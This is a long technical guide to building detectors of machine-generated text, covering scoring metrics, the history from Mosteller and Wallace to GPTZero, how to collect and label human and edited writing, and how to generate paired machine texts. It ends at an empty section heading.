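# Choosing features and collecting data for detectors of machine-generated text

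## What a detector of machine-generated text measures and how it is scored

A detector of machine-generated text is a program that estimates, from the wording of a document, whether a language model wrote it. Schools run detectors on essays, and journals, employers and review sites run them on submissions. A detector has no record of how a document was written, so it measures properties of the finished text and compares them with those of earlier text by people and language models. Its output therefore estimates how closely the document resembles each kind of text, and it can be wrong about who wrote any single document.

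Machine text is writing that a language model produces, and human text is writing that a person produces without one. Edited text is human text that a language model has revised. It is a separate case because both a person and a model contributed to the wording.

### Why machine text might leave traces

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. After "The committee approved the", it might give 0.20 to "budget", 0.15 to "plan" and less than one in a million to "giraffe". The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

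The same calculation works on text that the model did not write. Builders of detectors usually have no access to the generator, the model that produced the machine text, so they use another language model, the scoring model, to assign the probabilities.

Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, argue that detection relies on a gap between the distribution of human text and the distribution a model learns. A model learns an imperfect approximation of how people continue a text, and every token it produces comes from that approximation. Theory does not settle how useful this gap is for detection. Basani and Chen cite work arguing that detection becomes difficult or impossible as models approach human writing, and other work arguing that even a nearly perfect model remains detectable under certain conditions, such as when many samples are available.

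The way the software draws tokens can widen the gap. Common procedures choose the most likely tokens more often than sampling directly from the model's probabilities would, and *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) says this concentration leaves the traces that probability-based detectors exploit. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) compared 37 configurations and found that different procedures leave different signatures, some of which current detectors miss.

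Post-training also leaves traces in a model's text. In this stage, developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant, partly by training it on human preferences between answers. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to a small Llama base model and to its post-trained version, and had each write a continuation. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's output and 51.4 times in the post-trained model's. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of them more often than the real second halves of the abstracts did. Juzek and Ward then showed people pairs of abstracts of similar length, one with more of these words and one with fewer. People chose the abstract with more of them 52.4% of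 the time. Juzek and Ward hypothesize that preference training at scale turns such slight preferences into consistent overuse.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared continuations from post-trained and base models, with matched openings and lengths. The commercial detector Pangram flagged nearly all the continuations from post-trained models and fewer than one in ten from base models. Base models also approximate human writing imperfectly, so imperfect approximation alone cannot explain the result. A good current detector seems to respond in large part to the style of assistants.

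### Three kinds of detector

A feature is a number that a program computes from a text and passes to a detector, such as average sentence length or the share of words that are pronouns. A classifier is a program that turns features, or the text itself, into a score or a label. Training adjusts the classifier's internal settings to fit examples of known authorship, called training data.

The domain of a text is its kind, such as news, student essays or product reviews. If all the human texts in the training data are news reports and all the machine texts are essays, a classifier can separate them by features of news. It will then do well on other texts from the same collection without having learned anything about authorship. Domain is a confound here, meaning a property that differs between the human and machine texts for some reason other than who wrote them.

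The simplest detectors compute one score from a scoring model's probabilities and compare it with a threshold. For example, a detector may label a document as machine text if the average probability of its words is above the threshold. Researchers call these methods zero-shot because computing the score requires no labelled examples, although choosing a good threshold still requires texts of known origin.

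A feature-based detector computes several numbers from a text and passes them to a classifier. Basani and Chen's DivEye uses a scoring model such as GPT-2 to compute the surprisal of each token (the negative logarithm of its probability). It summarises the sequence in nine numbers, four for the distribution of surprisal and five for how surprisal changes from one token to the next. A standard classifier made of many small decision trees then uses these numbers to classify the text. Other feature-based detectors use counts of vocabulary and grammar, or combine such counts with surprisal features.

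Neural detectors work from the raw text, without hand-chosen features. Developers take a pre-trained language model, often RoBERTa, and fine-tune it on texts labelled as human or machine-written until it can distinguish the two. Because no one specifies what the model should measure, it is hard to tell which properties of the text it relies on.

*AdaDetectGPT* (2025) and *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) divide the field in much the same way, but the categories overlap. *AdaDetectGPT* presents a method between statistical scores and trained classifiers. Basani and Chen count DivEye as zero-shot because its scoring model needs no retraining, although its classifier learns from labelled texts. Watermarking differs from these approaches because whoever runs the generator adds a signal to the text as it is written.

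### Counting the errors

Most detectors give a text a score, then label it by comparing that score with a threshold. The hypothetical detector in the table below scores 100 human-written and 100 machine-generated texts from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more machine-like text.

| Score | Human texts | Machine texts |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.75 to 1 | 2 | 60 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 8 | 25 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 30 | 10 |
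| 0 to 0.25 | 60 | 5 |

With the threshold at 0.50, the detector flags 85 of the 100 machine texts, so its true positive rate, also called recall, is 85%. It also flags 10 of the 100 human texts, a false positive rate of 10%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the false positive rate to 2% and the true positive rate to 60%. Because the same detector produces both pairs of rates, a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

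AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human text, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The table yields 10,000 pairs of one human and one machine text. Each of the 60 machine texts in the top band outscores 98 human texts and ties with 2, which counts as 99, so the band adds 60 × 99 = 5,940. The other bands add 2,350, 750 and 150. The total is 9,190 out of 10,000, so the AUROC is 0.919.

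Macro F1 is computed at a fixed threshold. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of texts given a label that actually belong to that class. At a threshold of 0.50 the detector flags 95 texts, 85 of them correctly, so precision for machine text is 0.895, recall is 0.85 and F1 is 0.872. The same calculation for human text gives 0.878, and macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.875. Unlike the true and false positive rates, macro F1 depends on the proportion of human and machine texts. With 900 human and 100 machine texts and the same error rates, it drops to about 0.78, because the detector now flags more human texts than machine texts. Macro F1 scores from datasets with different proportions are therefore not comparable.

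AUROC can also mislead because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. In *GPTZero*, a technical paper from the detection company of that name, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested several open-source rivals on text from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models. One rival, Binoculars, computes a single score from two scoring models. Its AUROC was nearly the same on essays (0.835) and creative writing (0.824), but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught 41.9% of the machine essays and only 22.4% of the machine stories. On scientific abstracts its AUROC was 0.40, so it tended to rate machine abstracts as *less* machine-like than human ones. GPTZero has a commercial interest in such results, and it ran Binoculars with the ageing Llama 2 models. Adam and colleagues themselves attribute the poor scores to old scoring models.

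Scores on any of these measures also depend on how closely the test texts resemble the training data. In-distribution tests use texts from the same domains and generators as the training data, and out-of-distribution tests use texts from new ones. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) reports that neural classifiers do exceptionally well when the test and training data match closely. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the performance of feature-based detectors drops sharply on unfamiliar models and domains.

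Basani and Chen's comparison of DivEye with Longformer, a neural detector, gave less consistent results. With one domain and one generator, the two had similar AUROCs, 0.994 for DivEye and 0.990 for Longformer. With many domains and generators, all represented in training, DivEye fell to 0.880 while Longformer stayed at 0.990. Longformer scored higher on new generators, 0.950 to 0.859, and DivEye scored higher on new domains, 0.975 to 0.930. This evidence is not enough to rank the two kinds of detector. DivEye also scored higher on unseen domains than on the mixed collection it had trained on, which suggests that the test sets differ in difficulty and that a difference in scores between two of them does not reflect only how unfamiliar the text is.

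### From the Federalist Papers to GPTZero

People counted words to settle authorship long before language models existed. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) studied twelve of the Federalist Papers, essays from 1787–1788 supporting the United States Constitution, whose authorship had been claimed for both Alexander Hamilton and James Madison. Sentence length did not distinguish the two men, since Hamilton averaged 34.55 words and Madison 34.59. The best single discriminator was the word "upon", which Hamilton used about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about once per 6,000. Mosteller and Wallace regarded words like "war" as dangerous because their rate depends on the topic, and preferred "filler" words such as prepositions and conjunctions.

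For one of their analyses of the Federalist papers, Mosteller and Wallace chose and weighted words using about half of the papers of known authorship, then used the other half to check and calibrate the result. They warned that the few words that look best among many tend to perform worse on new material, with an "additional slump" when that material is unlike the old. They concluded that Madison wrote all twelve disputed papers. Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, credits them with two principles that later authorship research largely kept, which are to look for evidence among frequent words and to add up many weak clues. Their problem was easier than a detector's in one respect, because they had only two candidate authors, writing in the same series for the same cause, while a detector has to tell every possible human writer from every generator.

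*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) introduced the use of a scoring model. It colours each word of a text by its rank among the scoring model's predictions: green for the top 10, yellow for the rest of the top 100, red for the rest of the top 1,000 and purple for all others. Words outside the top 100 appeared about 2.4 times as often in human texts as in machine texts. In a trial, 35 students told real and generated texts apart with 54% accuracy without the colours and 72% with them.

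Gehrmann and colleagues also trained classifiers on four sources of text and tested them on two others. Classifiers using word ranks had an AUROC of 0.87, while those using average word probability had 0.71, with a spread of 0.25 across the tests. The human sources were children's books, *New York Times* articles and scientific abstracts, and the machine sources were GPT-2 samples and automated reports on sport and elections, so some of the separation may come from differences in domain. They note that Lavergne, Urvoy and Yvon found the opposite relation for entropy in 2008, and attribute the reversal to better language models.

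Detection reached the general public in January 2023, when Edward Tian, then a student at Princeton, released GPTZero. Michigan Public (2023) reported that more than 30,000 people tried it within a week and that the demand crashed the app. In Tech & Learning's *What is GPTZero?* and elsewhere, Tian explained GPTZero in terms of perplexity and burstiness. Perplexity is low when the scoring model gives a text's words high probability. Burstiness, as GPTZero uses the term, is roughly how much perplexity varies over a document.

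GPTZero no longer works the way that explanation describes. An update to Tian's *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection* dates the switch to deep learning to autumn 2023, but the old description remains below the update. In September 2025, GPTZero's help page *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* still listed both measures as in use; the July 2026 version describes them as formerly used. Secondary accounts that say GPTZero relies on perplexity are out of date, probably because they drew on these older descriptions.

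Adam and colleagues describe a neural network trained with supervision on documents from a database of more than 28 million. Its architecture is proprietary. The network classifies texts as human, AI or mixed, with edited text as a subclass of AI. They chose the design because it performed better in-distribution, but they also call in-distribution results "overly optimistic".

### Where computed features remain useful

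Statistical and stylometric features are still useful partly because they require little computation and are easy to interpret. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* describes methods based on them as having both advantages and being simple, but reports good results mainly against older generators and naive sampling. With nine named features, a builder can remove one, retrain the classifier and see how its performance changes. This explains the classifier's behaviour but does not show that its verdict on a given essay is right.

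Researchers also use features to study how machine and human writing differ, whether or not anyone builds a detector from the results. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) measured texts on six dimensions of style and found that a base model, Llama 3.1, came closest overall to human English, which fits the evidence on post-training. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares the grammar and vocabulary of older base models and newer instruction-tuned models with those of human news from two corresponding periods, so that changes in journalism aren't mistaken for differences between people and machines.

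*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) counted parts of speech in edited text. Three models cut pronouns by 40 to 60% when revising human drafts, and by 31 to 56% when asked for minimal edits. People revising drafts typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. Because each comparison starts from an existing draft, a difference in topic or domain is unlikely to explain the drop in pronouns.

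## Collecting human writing and deciding the labels

A detector builder has to label every training and test text by who wrote it. This is usually easy for machine texts, because the builder generated them. Human texts come from archives, websites, classrooms and paid writers, and labeling them requires assumptions about how they were written. Before collecting any, the builder also has to decide how to label a text that both a person and a model worked on.

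### Two labels or more

The simplest scheme has two labels, human and machine. An essay that a student wrote and a chatbot then revised fits neither, so the builder must leave it out or give it one of the two labels anyway.

The choice of label can change a detector's score greatly. Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark*, started from 15,722 human documents and had language models edit each one in eight steps, from 15% of its sentences to all of them. They label a document AI as soon as it contains one edited sentence. Fast-DetectGPT, which works from a scoring model's probabilities, correctly classified 83.7% of the original essays but only 19.7% of the versions after the first step. It flagged similar shares of both as AI, 16.3% of the originals and 19.7% of the lightly edited versions, so nearly all of the fall in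 accuracy came from the new label. Had the lightly edited essays kept the human label, its accuracy on them would have been 80.3%.

Bsharat and colleagues also label individual sentences and words. The word labels are imprecise because every word in an edited sentence counts as AI, including words that the model did not change.

GPTZero's "mixed" label is for documents with some human and some machine sentences. Adam and colleagues point out that a score of 50% from a two-label detector is ambiguous, because it could mean that half the document is almost certainly machine text or that there is a 50% chance that all of it is. They trained three versions of their network. One labelled mixed documents as AI, one labelled them by the majority of their sentences, and one used the separate "mixed" label. All three had an AUROC of about 0.96 on purely human and purely machine documents, so the extra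 label did not make the detector worse at this simpler task. When the test included mixed documents, the version with the extra label did best.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, distinguish who wrote a text's prose from who supplied its ideas, which gives four cases. For example, a person may write a story in their own words from a model's outline, or a model may write up a person's notes. They asked general-purpose models to judge each text instead of training a detector. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 judged the prose correctly for 96.5% of texts that were entirely a model's work and 81.2% of those with human ideas and AI prose. ProseLens, a trained detector, scored 93.4% and 48.2%.

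Part of that gap comes from differing definitions. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, and the lightest edits in their data change a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold. Because the same document can get different labels under the two definitions, Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on this case.

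Merging labels can hide such differences. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reduced Pangram's seven labels to three and included "possibly AI" and "likely AI" in its "mixed" group. That group therefore combines articles of uncertain authorship with articles that show evidence of both human and AI writing. To compare Pangram with GPTZero, the study took 500 articles that Pangram labeled AI and 500 that it labeled human, and counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as AI. The detectors disagreed on 118 articles, of which Pangram labeled 108 AI and GPTZero labeled them human. Treating "mixed" verdicts differently would have changed the number of disagreements. A builder who stores the original text, the edited version and the instruction to the model can apply any of these labeling schemes later.

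### Measuring the amount of editing

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, replace the yes-or-no question about editing with an edit ratio. They count the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the human text into the edited one (the Levenshtein distance), then divide by the length of the longer text:

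edit ratio = word-level edit distance ÷ number of words in the longer text

Suppose a student writes "The library should stay open later because many students work", which has 10 words. A model changes it to "The library should remain open later because many students have evening jobs", which has 12. Replacing "stay" with "remain" takes one substitution, and turning "work" into "have evening jobs" takes one substitution and two insertions. The distance is therefore 4, and the edit ratio is 4 ÷ 12, or 0.33.

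The ratio measures how much the word sequence changed, which can differ from how much a model contributed. If the model only moves the last clause to the front ("Because many students work, the library should stay open later"), it adds no new words, but the move still counts as four deletions and four insertions, so the ratio is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.80.

Shan and colleagues assign human texts a ratio of 0. They assign fully generated texts a ratio of 1 by convention, since these have no human original for comparison. For edited texts, they asked models to change 30%, 50% or 70% of a document, but used the measured ratio in their analysis because models do not follow such requests exactly. They need to distinguish edited texts from generated ones because editing and generation affect style differently.

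The wording of the instruction also affects how much a model changes the text. Adam and colleagues show one student's rough paragraph after four different requests. A request to improve the spelling and grammar left most of the student's sentence patterns in place, while "Polish this text" turned "gave a loving mood" into "creates a warm, loving tone". Even a request about wording can change the content when the original is unclear. In one version the student's parents helped other people, and in another, other people helped the student.

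GPTZero uses a similarity measure to choose examples for its "polished" class, its name for edited text. A model revises a human document, and the company compares the two versions using a Levenshtein ratio. This ratio rises as the texts become more alike, so it runs in the opposite direction to the edit ratio. Adam and colleagues keep the edited version only if

lower limit ≤ similarity to the original ≤ upper limit.

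The lower limit removes versions so different from the original that a model could have written them without seeing it. These would be labeled "polished" but look like ordinary machine text. The upper limit removes versions that are almost unchanged, because training on them would lead the network to classify human writing as polished. If similarity were one minus the edit ratio and the limits were 0.40 and 0.95, they would keep the first library sentence, at 0.67, and remove both the reordered one, at 0.20, and an unchanged version, at 1.00.

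GPTZero classified 4,175 of 4,631 polished test texts correctly, or 90%. It labeled 247 of the rest AI, 205 human and 4 mixed. On average, the texts it mistook for AI were less like their originals than those it mistook for human. People who submit documents do not filter them this way, so real edited text will include cases beyond both limits.

### Archives from before ChatGPT

Detector builders usually take human text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and some set an earlier cutoff to leave a margin. For *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, a study of detection in Russian, Kirichenko (2026) accepted only texts published before 1 January 2022 and confirmed the dates by two independent methods.

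Old web pages seem to contain very little machine text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 pages from a control period. An open detector had flagged 1,593 of the same pages, but Pangram found no AI writing in any of those, so the open detector's flags were probably mistakes. This check would miss text from any early generator that Pangram fails to recognise. Detectors built on newer models may well have this weakness. Adam and colleagues, for example, say that GPTZero may do poorly on GPT-2.

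A document with an early date can also contain later additions. Desai and colleagues found web text from before 2022 with AI-written summaries appended, and spam that looked machine-translated, among their supposedly human documents. They excluded both when they measured false positives.

Taking the human texts from an archive makes age a confound. If the human texts stop in 2021 and the machine texts date from 2026, a classifier can separate them by the years, events and products they mention. Desai and colleagues looked for reliance on such clues in the explanations that models gave for their verdicts. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 used a date to argue that the text was older than language models. Its accuracy on texts with human ideas and AI prose was 80.3%, but only 35.4% when it used that argument.

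They then replaced every year with "2026" in 190 dated documents. For Opus 5.5 and two other strong models, at most four verdicts changed on either prose or ideas, no more than when they reran the same prompt. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 of its verdicts about ideas, 29 of them to AI. The strong models mentioned dates but didn't depend on them much. A classifier trained on a collection with this flaw may depend on dates more, because training rewards any clue that separates the labels.

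Human writing has changed since the archives closed. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, cite evidence that people now use more of the words that models overuse. Testing a detector only on old texts could therefore understate how often it will mislabel current human writing as machine-generated.

Consent is another problem, since people who posted comments or reviews years ago rarely agreed to have them used in a detector. Removing names protects these people less than it once did. Desai and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2, given a single text and no list of candidates, named the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users.

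### Recent writing and commissioned writing

Recent texts have current topics and language, but a builder needs evidence of how people wrote them. Publication in a newspaper is no longer enough evidence, as the title of *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* indicates. Gemini 4 Carbon, another model that Desai and colleagues tested, flagged one of 9,687 trusted human documents and about four (0.5%) of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human. Nobody can tell whether the model or Pangram was wrong about those articles.

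Selecting human texts with a detector lets through any machine text that the detector fails to recognise. It also removes human texts that resemble machine text, so the false positive rate measured on the remaining texts is lower than the rate on human writing in general.

Records of the writing process are better evidence. Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 paid participants about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, logging keystrokes, pasting and switches between browser tabs. The share of participants they suspected of using a model ranged from under 10% on the recruitment site Prolific to over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. These shares are estimates, because Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used a model. A log is stronger evidence of how words entered a form than of where they came from. Logging is also intrusive, and Xu and Malkin told participants in advance that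 they would record typing, clicks and mouse movements.

Commissioning new writing lets a builder set the topic, ask for consent and record each writer's background. But it costs money and yields less varied text, and unsupervised writers may still use a model. Asking them not to can help. Xu and Malkin found no model use among the 50 Prolific participants they asked to avoid AI. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well because answer quality fell.

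Supervision gives stronger evidence that a person wrote the text. *Lexical diversity, syntactic complexity, and readability* (Fredrick and Craven, 2025) used 50 essays that university students in the United Arab Emirates wrote in a monitored classroom, with informed consent. The students had 10 minutes to plan and 30 to write. Monitoring makes secret AI use unlikely, but the sample is narrow because it contains only timed essays by people writing in a second language.

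### How the human comparison group changes the result

Fredrick and Craven gave GPT-4 Turbo the same essay prompts as the students and asked for essays of the students' average length. The type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words, averaged 0.69 for the machine essays and 0.61 for the student essays. On MTLD, a measure of vocabulary range that depends less on text length, the machine essays scored 118 and the student essays 66.56. Nguyen, in *Corpus-Based Comparison of ChatGPT and Student Writing on Speaking Prompts*, found a similar difference with Vietnamese learners of English, with type-token ratios of 0.70 for ChatGPT and 0.63 for the students.

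Most earlier studies found the opposite. In *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, a survey of 44 studies, Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025) report that all but two of the studies measuring lexical diversity found machine text less diverse than human text.

Kirichenko attributes the conflict to the choice of human writers. If Fredrick and Craven had used writers with an average type-token ratio of 0.75, the same machine essays would have been less diverse than the human ones. A classifier trained with those writers would learn to treat a varied vocabulary as a sign of human text, while one trained with the writers they did use would learn to treat it as a sign of machine text.

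But these studies also used different generators. Of the 44 studies in the survey, 25 used GPT-3.5. One of them, by Herbold and colleagues in 2023, found that human essays were more diverse than those from GPT-3.5 but less diverse than those from GPT-4, so changing the generator alone can reverse the result.

For *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025) paid 240 people on Prolific to answer one essay question. The writers were in eight groups of 30, defined by education and by whether English was their first language. Lexical diversity did not differ significantly between the groups. Essays from four ChatGPT models were more diverse than the human essays overall, and weak English among the human writers cannot explain this, because even native speakers with doctorates differed from every model on five of the six measures.

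Groups of 30 could miss a small difference, and all these people were answering the same question for a paid online panel. Professional writers whose work has been edited might differ from the panel members more than the panel members differed from each other. Kirichenko's explanation remains plausible, but the direct evidence on lexical diversity favours the generator as the explanation. A study would have to compare the same machine texts with several kinds of human writer to separate the two explanations.

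### Recording skill, brief and house style

The effect of skill is clearer for sentence structure. *ArguGPT* (2023), which compared human essays with output from early GPT models, found that six measures of sentence complexity rose steadily across three levels of essay score. Some of its human essays were model answers for people preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study, so they are weak evidence of how a typical candidate writes.

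Fredrick and Craven found another effect of skill when they measured the average length of a main clause together with its dependent clauses. The average was 23.61 words in the student essays and 15.91 in GPT-4 Turbo's text. They attributed the difference partly to run-on sentences and weak punctuation in the students' writing. A classifier trained on these texts could learn to treat long, loosely joined sentences as a sign of human writing, and then mistake a more careful student's essay for machine text.

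The brief and the house style can have similar effects. Kirichenko argues that strict specifications narrow a writer's choice of words, editors standardise structure, and templates dictate formatting. To test the first claim, he had the same models write on the same tasks under a neutral brief and a strict editorial one. Although the authorship was the same, the strict brief lowered the scores from three of his four detection methods and raised the score from the other, so a builder cannot correct for it by adding a fixed amount to the score.

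Kirichenko graded the strictness of each human source's editorial rules before reading its texts, so that machine-like wording could not influence the grade. All the texts at the strictest level turned out to be scientific, and all those at the loosest were free-form prose. He therefore could not separate the effect of editorial rules from that of genre, and he withdrew the planned estimate before computing any scores. A builder who wants that comparison needs strictly and loosely edited texts within the same genre.

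### GPTZero's data by domain

Adam and colleagues list the contents of GPTZero's training database as follows.

| Domain | Documents | Labels present |
|---|---:|---|
| Academic | 1.25 million | AI, human |
| Conversation | 32,000 | AI |
| Encyclopedia | 2.8 million | AI, human |
| Essay | 234,000 | AI, human |
| News | 16 million | AI, human |
| Questions and answers | 65,000 | AI, human |
| Reviews | 173,000 | AI, human |
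| Web articles | 8 million | AI, human |

News and web articles make up 84% of the database, and essays less than 1%. The training proportions may differ, because Adam and colleagues say they can adjust the selection to favour particular domains or accuracy on human documents. They also group the verdicts that users dispute, to find domains where the database has few documents. The list does not give the number of human and AI documents within each domain, so a domain with both labels could still have far more of one than the other.

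The conversation domain has only AI-labeled documents. If a network were trained on those 32,000 documents without adjustment, domain would be a proxy for authorship, and the network could learn that short turns, questions and direct replies mean AI. To prevent this, the builder could add human conversations, leave the domain out, or limit its influence during training. GPTZero balances its data during development, so it may already correct for this. Testing the detector on human conversations would show whether any correction works.

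## Generating the machine writing: models, prompts and sampling settings

In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024), who work at the company behind the detector Pangram, write each prompt from one human text and ask the model for the same topic and length. This produces a paired text, a machine text that matches one human text in topic, length and kind, which they call a "synthetic mirror". They warn against the quickest method, which is to ask a model for as many essays or reviews as the builder has human ones. The model then picks its own topics, lengths and level of sophistication, and a classifier can separate the machine texts from the human ones by those choices.

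For a builder who already has the human texts, the procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the generators, and record each one's exact version, the date and the means of access (an app, a programming interface or a local copy).
2. Write a prompt template for each domain and fill it in from each human text.
3. Choose and record the sampling settings, which control how the software draws each token.
4. Spread every generator across every domain, so that no model supplies only one kind of writing.
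5. Discard failed outputs, and apply the same minimum length to the human texts.
6. Keep both halves of a pair on the same side of the split between training and test data.

How a model is accessed matters because some tools add their own instructions. Kirichenko accessed two of his four models through command-line programs that added instructions he cannot recover, so he doesn't attribute differences between these sources to the models alone.

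Discarding outputs can also introduce bias. Kirichenko first planned to regenerate any text shorter than 480 words. One of his three briefs tended to produce shorter texts, so the rule would have replaced more texts from that brief and distorted the comparison between briefs. He lowered the limit to 50 words, which catches only outright failures.

### Three kinds of prompt

MAGE, a 2024 detection dataset with texts from 27 models, used continuation, topical and specified prompts, which differ in how much information about the human text they give the model.

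A continuation prompt gives the model the opening of a human text to continue. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the opening is 30 words long in MAGE. The opening fixes the subject and pulls the model towards the original's style, which makes the human and machine texts harder to tell apart. If the builder leaves a 30-word opening in a 60-word machine text, half of that text is human. If the builder cuts the opening from the machine texts only, then only the machine texts start in the middle of a thought. Cutting the same words from both avoids both problems. A model can also reproduce the rest of the original. El Attar and colleagues discarded three continuations of short stories because they were identical to the human versions.

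A topical prompt gives the model a subject or title. Shan and colleagues used one that asks for a Wikipedia article of at least 250 words titled "Nevadaplano". Wording from the human article cannot leak into the result, but the model decides which facts to include, in what order and at what level. The human article may be much longer and contain more names, dates and measurements. A classifier could learn to treat such detail as a sign of human writing, even though the machine text lacks it only because the prompt did not supply it.

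A specified prompt adds requirements, such as an audience, a voice or a list of points. These can make the output match more properties of the human text, but they can also create new differences. In some of their prompts for Reddit questions, Shan and colleagues ask for the voice of a ten-year-old child who may make mistakes. The Reddit users who wrote the human answers had no such instruction, so the two sets of answers differ in assigned voice as well as authorship.

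A prompt gives the model the most information when it includes the human text. Shan and colleagues' example prompt for scientific abstracts includes the original abstract and asks the model to rephrase it. They count the result as generated, but it is closer to edited text, since a person supplied all the content and much of the wording. Giving such texts the same label as texts the model wrote from scratch trains the classifier on two different tasks.

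### A pair made from a product review

For reviews, Emi and Spero use a template with three blanks: the star rating, the name of the business and the number of words. Suppose a customer gives three stars to a kettle, here called the Harrow:

> Bought this for my mum after her old one died. Boils fast and the handle stays cool, but the lid sticks and you need two hands to open it. Fine for the price.

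The review has 33 words, so the prompt becomes "Write a 3 star review for the Harrow kettle. Make the review around 33 words long." A model might answer:

> The Harrow kettle is decent but not exceptional. It heats water quickly and looks sleek, but the lid feels flimsy and the cord is rather short.

The two reviews match in product, rating and length (34 words against 33), so a classifier cannot use any of these to separate them. It can still use the missing pronoun in "Bought this" or the balanced summing-up at the end, which may well reflect who wrote each text. However, only the machine review names the kettle. The prompt gave the model that name, while the customer was writing on a page that already showed it. If this happens across thousands of pairs, a product name in the first sentence becomes a sign of machine text.

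The machine version also lacks the mother and her broken kettle. The builder could get a closer match by adding them and the sticking lid to the prompt, but the model would then be writing up a customer's experience, which Desai and colleagues would classify as human ideas with AI prose. Closer matching removes more confounds but puts more human material into the machine text, so the builder has to choose a rule for which facts to pass on and apply it to every pair.

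For essays, Emi and Spero sometimes use two requests. The first gives the model the human essay and asks for a title, and the second asks for an essay with that title and the original length. The title is meant to provide the topic without the original sentences. In their example, the two requests appear to belong to one conversation. If so, the human essay is still in the model's context when it generates the new one. Sending the second request in a new conversation would prevent that.

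Models also tend to add remarks such as "Sure, here is an essay" before or after their answers. Emi and Spero tell the model to leave these out and then filter the output for any that remain, because a classifier would otherwise rely on little else. Newer models still add such remarks. Of the 270 texts that Kirichenko generated with DeepSeek V4 Pro, 99 opened by addressing the client who had ordered the text, and he removed those passages.

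For a later system, described in *Pangram at GenAI Detection Task 3*, Emi, Spero and Masrour (2025) also discarded any output in which at least half the text repeated the prompt. During training, they hid 15% to 75% of the tokens in about half the examples so that the network could not rely on a few common phrases.

### Retraining on human texts that the detector gets wrong

Emi and Spero had about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, 15 million of them reviews, so generating a machine-written counterpart for each was impractical. It also would not have helped much. In their tests, accuracy levelled off at about 40,000 training texts per domain and did not exceed 98% even with a million texts in total. They suggest that most pairs are so easy that the network soon stops learning from them.

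To find difficult human texts, they trained a first network on about 40,000 texts per domain and ran it over the whole pool of human documents. Every document it classified as machine text was a false positive. They randomly sampled up to 10,000 false positives from each domain except student writing, which had too few documents. They then generated a mirror for each false positive, added both to the training set and trained the network again. They repeated this procedure until a new version was no better than the last.

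If the kettle review were among the errors, the next network would train on it, labeled "human", and on its mirror, a new machine review of the same kettle. Without the mirrors, adding thousands of difficult human reviews could teach the network that short, plain, three-star reviews come from people, and it would then miss machine reviews of that kind.

The first network's false positive rate of 1.81% on reviews implies roughly 270,000 errors among 15 million, far more than one round could use. For news, a rate of 0.55% on 500,000 articles implies only about 2,750 errors, short of the 10,000 limit. The loop therefore needs a very large collection of human writing, and it runs out of false positives first in domains where the collection is small or the detector is already good.

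Emi and Spero measured the effect on about 4 million human documents that they had kept out of training.

| Domain | False positive rate before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviews | 1.81% | 0.02% |
| Wikipedia | 5.34% | 0.05% |
| Scientific papers | 1.54% | 0.04% |
| News | 0.55% | 0.001% |
| All domains, weighted | 2.29% | 0.02% |

The fall in errors on unseen documents shows that the network did not simply memorise its corrections. Both versions trained with mirrors, so the improvement is evidence for the retraining but does not show how much the pairing contributes. The comparison covers only human texts, so it does not show whether the later network missed more machine texts.

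Two of the report's other figures are hard to reconcile with its text. Emi and Spero say that performance on student writing did not change, but their table shows the false positive rate there falling from 0.75% to 0.04%. For email, which they kept out of training to test a new domain, the table gives 0.00% after retraining and the text gives 0.8%. The claim that the benefit spreads to new domains depends on these figures, but the large fall in the main domains does not.

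### Choosing and updating the generators

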